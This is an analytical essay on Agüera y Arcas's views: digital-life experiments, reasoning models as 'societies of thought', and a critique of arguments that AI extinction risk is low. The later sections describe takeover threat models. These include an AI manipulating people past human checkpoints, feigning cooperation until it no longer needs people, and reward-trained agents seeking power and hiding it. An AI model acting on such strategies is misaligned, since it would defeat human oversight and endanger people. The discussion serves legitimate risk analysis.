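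A mirror image would normally be useless as a program. But if the original string also ends with `]>.{[`, its mirror image begins with `[{.>]` and can also copy itself, and the copy it makes is identical to the original. The 54 bytes in between can have any value except zero. If such a string doubled its numbers every epoch, it would fill the population in 17 epochs.

To detect a takeover, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy. It is the unpredictability of single bytes, in bits, minus the number of bits per byte that remain after the population is compressed. Random strings score about zero, because their bytes are unpredictable and compression cannot shorten them. A population of identical bytes also scores zero, since both numbers are zero. But if one string of 64 different bytes has copied itself everywhere, each byte considered alone carries 6 bits and the whole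 population compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or about a billion pairings per run. They could also arise with mutation switched off. So copying can begin without a designer or a target, at least in this setting. Earlier experiments had come close to this result. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Thomas Ray's artificial world Tierra started from a replicator Ray had written by hand, but John Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

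BFF is still far simpler than biology. The computer supplies the machinery that runs the code, and a single-character instruction copies a byte. A cell has to build the machinery that reads and copies its DNA, and a theory of how life began has to explain much of that machinery's origin. The ability to compute also doesn't guarantee that replicators will appear. The team tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Replicators are possible in it, but none appeared. Nobody can yet predict which kinds of code, let alone which kinds of chemistry, will produce them.

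### Whether merging does the work

Agüera y Arcas also concluded from the experiment that mergers like those in symbiogenesis drive the growth of complexity at every scale. Symbiogenesis, which the biologist Lynn Margulis championed, is the origin of a new kind of organism when formerly separate ones merge. For example, mitochondria, which supply energy to animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. According to the abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, in Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), digital life evolves by merging rather than by the random mutation and selection of the usual Darwinian story.

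His own team has since undercut that reading in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a July paper that he co-wrote. The team used a new detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. This let them compare the interacting population with chance by counting how many programs each method went through before the first replicator appeared.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
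|---|---|
| Strings interacting in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting strings write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction beat blind chance by a factor of six, but random search with a sensible mix of bytes easily beat interaction. (The value 64 helps because it lets the two heads start at matching places in the two halves.) The result also held when the researchers mutated existing strings a little at a time, but only with a well-chosen mix. When all byte values were equally likely and each byte had a 1% chance of changing, the search took 440 million programs. So someone had to tune the randomness, but most of the tuning was simply giving instructions and filler an equal chance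 of being picked.

Knierim and colleagues also blocked mergers by cancelling any interaction that copied together pieces with too long a history of earlier combination. Replicators still emerged, a little more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Merging in BFF therefore matters for how replicators spread, not for how they first emerge. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they do not consider BFF "an effective model of these processes".

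This removes the experimental support for treating symbiogenesis as the general source of novelty, though it does not affect Margulis's account of mitochondria, which has its own evidence. It also removes any ground for the suggestion, made by one reviewer of the book, that natural selection may lose its primacy in the theory of evolution. Agüera y Arcas had in any case told Crockett that the experiment shows "a Darwinian selection for purpose right from the beginning". Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) have begun to study whether the replicators can learn to do anything besides copy. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, they give random 32-byte programs a task.

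### From merging to social intelligence

Prediction matters in his theory because anything that copies itself in a changing environment, among other life, does better if it can anticipate what comes next, as he explained to Cashin-Garbutt (2025) in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*. Other living things are the hardest part of the environment to anticipate, so partners in a symbiosis have to model each other. When they merge, their computing power adds up and they compute in parallel.

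Agüera y Arcas and Manyika trace this through a series of transitions. Self-sustaining chemical cycles combined with fatty membranes to make cells, simple cells combined into complex ones, and complex cells combined into bodies. A human brain is some 86 billion neurons computing together, and a society is many brains dividing up the work. They conclude that intelligence is "fundamentally social" and that size alone will not produce more of it.

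The ladder is a good description of how parts come to form wholes, but the step from merging to modelling is not well supported. Mitochondria have transferred most of their genes to the cell nucleus and do one job, which suggests that a partner can need to predict very little after a merger. The argument works better for animals that live in groups but stay separate, because each has to guess what the others will do.

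He has looked for the same pattern inside AI. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a January paper he co-wrote, proposes that they reason well because this working resembles an argument among several people. He and his co-authors gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's.

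With the length of the working held constant, questions and answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's working than in that of DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built from the same base. The gap between QwQ-32B and its counterpart was 46 points, and QwQ-32B also showed more of the other three behaviours. The researchers report more shifts of perspective and more reconciliation for DeepSeek-R1, but they do not report more conflict, the behaviour most like a debate.

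To test whether any of this helps, they intervened in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They strengthened a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number from a few given ones. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

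The doubling is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for a "society" than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers instead strengthened a randomly chosen conversational pattern, it beat a randomly chosen non-conversational one by only about four percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from the surprise pattern in particular, and a model that keeps writing "Oh!" may simply be prompting itself to check its work. The model did make nearly six more checks per problem. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to checking and similar habits, and they decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion.

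Their training experiments provide better evidence. They rewarded a small model for correct answers, plus a little for the right format, and it began to question itself and change perspective without any reward for doing so. They also trained models beforehand on worked solutions, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps, the model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. In a second family of models, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Both groups had practised on the same problems with correct answers, so the difference came from how the solutions were written, though these were very small models doing simple tasks.

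### Many minds and their institutions

By March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas were using the finding as a premise, writing in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models on hard problems. The causal tests had used much smaller models, mostly on Countdown puzzles.

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, so they think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one machine improves itself until it leaves humanity behind, is almost certainly wrong. Primate brains grew with the size of the group. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand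 the economy he was helping to run, but the system still worked. Evans and colleagues see language models, which learned from the record of these exchanges, as the next step, and they expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in shifting teams. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas had already dismissed arguments over the date of AGI as close to absurd and described a world of many different intelligences, such as the octopus, a "tightly knit community of eight arms".

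The history is suggestive, but it does not settle whether the next step will involve many independent actors. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that copies itself, hands out parts of a task and recombines the results. By their account, thousands of copies of one model working for one company towards one goal would count as a society, though almost anyone else would call them a single actor. A debate inside DeepSeek-R1 also takes place within one system. Intelligence can grow through cooperation among many minds even if power ends up in very few hands.

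Evans and colleagues recognize that danger and propose institutional alignment, which means keeping AI agents in line through roles, norms and mutual checks, as courts and markets do for people, as well as by training each model. Today's main alignment method has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to produce what they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. A courtroom functions because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects, and a court's AI could examine another branch of government's risk assessments. People would hold some of the roles. The proposal follows the American founders' principle that power should check power.

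This is a sensible guide to oversight, and it addresses something that training one model at a time leaves out. But courts do depend on who fills the roles. They work when the judge and the attorney have different interests and both have something to lose by breaking the rules. If both are copies of the same model, they may share the same blind spots, and no one has shown how to punish an agent that can be deleted and restarted without loss. The paper reports no test of such an institution. Individual models would still have to meet some minimum standard of conduct first, just as officials must have some minimum of honesty.

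### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the ambition of *What Is Intelligence?* but complained about its length. In the Financial Times' *Is the essence of life computational?*, John Thornhill called it "entertaining and thought-provoking" but warned that specialists might find its reductionism jarring and that its many digressions make it demanding to read. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* suggested that if anyone discovers universal laws of how brains and AI learn, Agüera y Arcas will deserve credit. His interviewer at the Poggio Lab said the book's admirers include the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and Melanie Mitchell, who opposed him in the debate about common sense.

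Jane Goodall, an emeritus professor at Western Sydney University (not the primatologist), wrote the most searching of these reviews. She wrote it for *The Conversation*, and the Jamaica Gleaner reprinted it as *Is AI really 'intelligent'?* (2026). She thought the book's ideas were important and might be part of a major change in how people think about intelligence, but she could not see why it needed the history of industrialisation or the Pirahã people of the Amazon. She thought natural selection might lose its primacy. She also asked whether a kidney or a leaf has intelligence if intelligence is simply function.

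### Whether the words still mean anything

Goodall's question leads to the theory's most serious difficulty. The terms "computation" and "prediction" may become so broad that they apply to everything and therefore don't explain anything.

Agüera y Arcas's claim that life is computation holds up fairly well when he keeps to von Neumann's idea that living things reproduce by reading and copying coded instructions. That idea could have been false, since crystals and fires spread without any code, and biologists might have found that cells do the same. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika even allow that the first steps towards life involved no heritable code, so their definition excludes some things. Extending the claim to all matter creates a problem, because if rocks compute too, computing can't be what separates a kidney from a rock. Their essay also discusses the physicist John Wheeler's idea that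 the universe itself is computational, though they concede that this is hard to prove or disprove. Benjamin Bratton's foreword to the book goes further and describes the building blocks of reality as computational.

His claim that all life involves prediction is harder to defend. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that intelligence means modelling the world, oneself and others in order to persist, and that "the moment you have a living system, it has to be intelligent". His own experiment produced a counterexample. The string that begins with `[{.>]` copies itself and passes on its form, and his team presents such strings as minimal artificial life. Yet it does the same thing whatever its partner contains, and it has no model of anything. He could reply that the string's structure embodies a prediction that there will be 64 bytes beside it to overwrite. But by that standard a key predicts a lock,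 and "prediction" no longer refers to anything a theory of intelligence would need to explain.

His evidence from language models is much stronger, because prediction has a definite meaning there and training networks to predict did produce general abilities. He thinks this vindicates the predictive brain hypothesis, the older idea in neuroscience that brains evolved to predict the future. The language model results show that learning to predict can produce a great deal of intelligence, but they don't establish his book's suggestion that prediction "may be the whole story".

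Reasoning models give good grounds to doubt that it is. Their developers start with a network trained to predict text, then reward it for getting answers right. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained on Countdown could solve almost none of the puzzles after learning only to predict text. After 250 steps of reward, it solved about 58%, and its output regularly included checks of its own work and attempts at another approach.

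## The argument that extinction by AI is unlikely and should not be a global priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI researchers. The signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agüera y Arcas replied in *Noema* that July with three Montreal researchers, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. Their essay, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely".

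Their claim is narrower than the title. They call extinction by AI "extremely unlikely", without giving a probability, but say it "is not an impossibility", and they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. They support some research on the risk, especially on giving AI a sense of ethics and detecting manipulation. They also accept that a flawed and fairly stupid AI could kill millions of people, for example if a government built it into a nuclear strike system. But they oppose ranking rogue superintelligence with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because they expect this to draw laws, money and attention away from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs.

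### Three routes and their checkpoints

Richards and colleagues say that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI can do none of these today. They also see checkpoints on each route, visible steps toward extinction at which people could intervene.

AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so it would have to stop needing people before it could compete with them for resources. That would take automated mines, ships, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and automated logistics between them. Only then might a superintelligence decide that humans were a drain on resources. Richards and colleagues expect this automation to take a long time, because robots improve much more slowly than software.

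AI cannot hunt people, but it could kill a great many if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. A government would first have to decide to build autonomous weapons of that kind, which the four authors say everyone should try to stop. The environmental change they have in mind is mostly carbon emissions. AI's emissions were tiny in 2023 compared with those of construction and transport, and people can choose not to build more data centres.

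Checkpoints protect people only if people act on what they see. Dispatches' opinion essay *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts, after the company refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Although the dispute was not about weapons of mass destruction, it shows a government pushing past the kind of limit the argument relies on. Money could also discourage people from acting. Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, points out that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. He also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks solar panels and data centres will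 probably cover the entire surface of the Earth, which would be a much larger environmental change than the one the argument considers.

They do consider that a superintelligence might talk people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They propose teaching people to resist manipulation and developing software against it, as companies already do for phishing. This would help against today's scams, but every checkpoint depends on a human decision, so an AI that could reliably manipulate people could get past all of them.

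### An AI that needs people

Richards and colleagues go further and argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would see that it needs people as much as humans need oxygen-producing plants. They therefore think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is "far more likely" than competition.

People know they depend on plants, however, and have still cleared a large share of the world's forests. An AI that needed workers for its mines and power stations would not necessarily need eight billion of them, or need them to be free. It might also expect to manage without them one day. In that case it would have good reason to keep people alive and content until then, and its good behaviour would not show what it would do afterwards.

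*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand itself even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He notes that delivery robots worked well six years ago but still are not everywhere, that robot hands are clumsy and motors wear out, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of its staff. Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does, and that companies will pay a lot to automate chip production.

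Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She wants someone to map the whole chain of production and track how quickly that number falls, which would give the checkpoints something to measure. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough. Lee doubts so few could do it, but he accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes nobody would tolerate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, imagines something similar as a step towards converting car factories to make robots. Superintelligences might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone, as the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises it.

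The 2023 essay has held up fairly well on robots. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. His median date for full automation is 2040. Slow robotics makes an early extinction less likely, because an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply, but it does much less to keep people in charge.

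### Evolution as a guide

The expectation of mutualism also rests on a general argument about evolution. Richards and colleagues argue that species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and that natural selection often produces cooperation. They are responding to the view that a superintelligence would destroy humanity because cleverer species naturally eliminate less clever ones. Cleverer species do not always outlast less clever ones. When plants spread in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

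The example of the plants refutes the idea that intelligence alone decides who survives, but it is an odd source of comfort. The plants made the world unliveable for others simply by growing, without competing with the animals or hunting them. People who worry about superintelligence fear much the same thing, that an AI will destroy humanity as a side effect of doing something else.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew the opposite lesson from biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three, because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.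 He expects competing companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which he thinks will be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or partners who can return the favour, and he doubts that people will be either to AIs that surpass them at everything.

Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine* that it matters who does the selecting. Dog breeders kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as wolves. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness by default as long as people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it.

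Boudry and Friederich's reply is a better defence against Hendrycks than anything in the 2023 essay, but it relies on human control, whereas Agüera y Arcas expects cooperation to emerge from the relationship itself. The two philosophers also warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could select for lethality just as some breeders select for vicious dogs. They expect regulators to find AI harder to manage than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs selfish and very dangerous if the systems went "feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision.

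Agüera y Arcas's experiment with random code supports the same conclusion. Nobody chose among the programs, and the successful ones took over by overwriting their neighbours. They are much too simple for us to predict AI's behaviour from them, but they show that selection can reward something other than partnership when nobody is doing the choosing. Even in symbiogenesis, a partner can lose its independence. Mitochondria, for example, can no longer live outside other cells.

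He still held the general view in 2026. In March he and his co-authors argued that any intelligence explosion would involve many cooperating minds. According to Long Now's announcement for a talk scheduled for that October, *Baratunde Thurston & Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), he holds that life does not usually thrive through dominance hierarchies and that cooperation is "as vital a force as competition". This is easier to defend than the 2023 claim that mutualism is far more likely, but less reassuring, because it leaves open whether cooperation or competition will prevail between people and AI.

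### Subgoals and loss of control

Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside a different argument for the danger, known as instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and stops others from interfering, so a capable AI with a badly specified goal might seek power even if nobody had bred it or told it to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument well before 2023, but Richards and colleagues do not discuss it. The closest they come is mentioning that manipulative behaviour can "emerge spontaneously". Agüera y Arcas's idea that people can tell language models in words how to behave is a partial answer, since it would at least make goals easier to specify.

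The four authors also leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The usual definition of existential risk includes such futures, so the authors cannot show that existential risk is an illusion by arguing only about extinction.

Paul Christiano is worried about this. He helped invent the technique of training language models on human ratings, and he joined the OpenAI board in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explains that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He also thinks AI may soon automate AI research. Within six months of that, he says, algorithms could improve more than they have in nearly a decade, and the result would be superintelligence. He expects people to lose control of it permanently unless alignment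 becomes more robust, and says most people could then die.

No step in this sequence requires robots. In November Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there might be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. According to Patel's summary, he also argued that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, people could lose the ability to intervene long before anyone automates the mines. The physical checkpoints would still exist, but an AI might control what happens at them.

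In September Christiano put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, figures that he says express subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that at a public lecture that month he gave "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome, in which misaligned AI leaves a listener dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. Erdil is more sceptical about the speed of progress, but Patel reports that he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert.

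### Pascal's wager

Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. If damnation is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every earthly concern. They say that people who warn of extinction similarly treat an unlikely event as infinitely bad, and that this ends any reasoned debate.

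But the case for concern does not depend on infinite stakes. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. That figure counts only people who are alive now.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |

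The argument therefore depends on how likely extinction by AI is. Richards and colleagues note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which makes sense because the chance of one is so low. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. If extinction by rogue AI were similarly unlikely, Richards and colleagues would be right to give it low priority.

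Many specialists put the risk much higher. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). An Anthropic safety researcher has put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. These are guesses, and they may be badly wrong. But even if the true chance were 1%, a tenth as high, the expected deaths would exceed most estimates of the 1918 influenza pandemic's toll. The essay's argument about checkpoints is too weak to show that the chance is much lower than 1%.

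To set priorities, governments need to know what their spending will achieve as well as how many deaths to expect. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected 8 million lives, but nobody can yet show that a particular programme would cut it that much. Richards and colleagues rightly complain that speculation about a superintelligence's tactics yields few concrete measures. That is a reason to look for better measures, but it isn't evidence about how likely the disaster is.

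### What researchers' behaviour shows

The essay offers one piece of indirect evidence about the probability of extinction. Its authors ask why researchers who really believed in the danger would not stop all AI research, bomb data centres, or at least accept controls like those on nuclear weapons research. They suspect that most AI researchers would reject all of these, and infer that "at some level" those researchers think extinction is a distant possibility. In 2026, Wilkins made much the same argument about Christiano, asking why anyone who believed such things would not spend every waking hour ripping wires out of the walls.

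This was weak evidence even in 2023. Someone can believe in the danger and still think that bombing data centres is wrong, or that a rival would carry on if one company stopped. Christiano says he joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk.

The behaviour has also changed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which belongs to the same company as Agüera y Arcas's group, backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block risky training. Constantin (2026)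 reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks the labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now".

The essay inferred from researchers' refusal of tight controls that they did not believe in the risk. These people no longer refuse such controls, and by the same reasoning their willingness is evidence that they do believe in it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the letter asks for the means to slow down, Amodei opposes a general pause, and the companies are still building more powerful models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

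### Attention to present harms

Richards and colleagues also argue that because attention is finite, making extinction a priority may weaken efforts against known harms. Work on known harms, they say, does not weaken efforts to prevent extinction. This argument could hold even if the risk of extinction is substantial.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate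 harms. Overall, participants remained much more concerned about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funding bodies, which can pass only so many laws and award only so many grants. Policies can also conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which might prevent a dangerous system from spreading but could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. A survey of people reading headlines cannot measure how often such conflicts arise.

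Agüera y Arcas's own concern about present harms long predates the essay. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), he, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov examined a claim by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that software could identify criminals from their faces with nearly 90% accuracy. Wu and Zhang had used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them convicted criminals. One of their main findings was that the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller in the criminals. The three critics pointed out that smiling widens this angle. The software had probably learned to tell slight smiles from frowns, and the criminals' photographs came from a different source.

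Mitchell, Todorov and Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in January 2018, after Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could predict sexual orientation from dating-site photos. Given photos of one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the network was partly detecting differences in face shape caused by hormones before birth.

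The critics surveyed 8,000 Americans and found more ordinary explanations. Straight women wore make-up more often than lesbians, while gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. For pairs of women, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Six more yes-or-no questions about things like hair length and working outdoors raised this to 70%, almost as good as the network. Camera angle could explain some of the apparent differences in face shape, because straight men tended to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger, and straight women from above.

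The survey undermined the biological explanation, but it did not show that the software was harmless. Wang and Kosinski had presented their work as a warning about privacy, and that warning still applies, because a government could use glasses and make-up to identify gay people as easily as it could use the shape of their faces.
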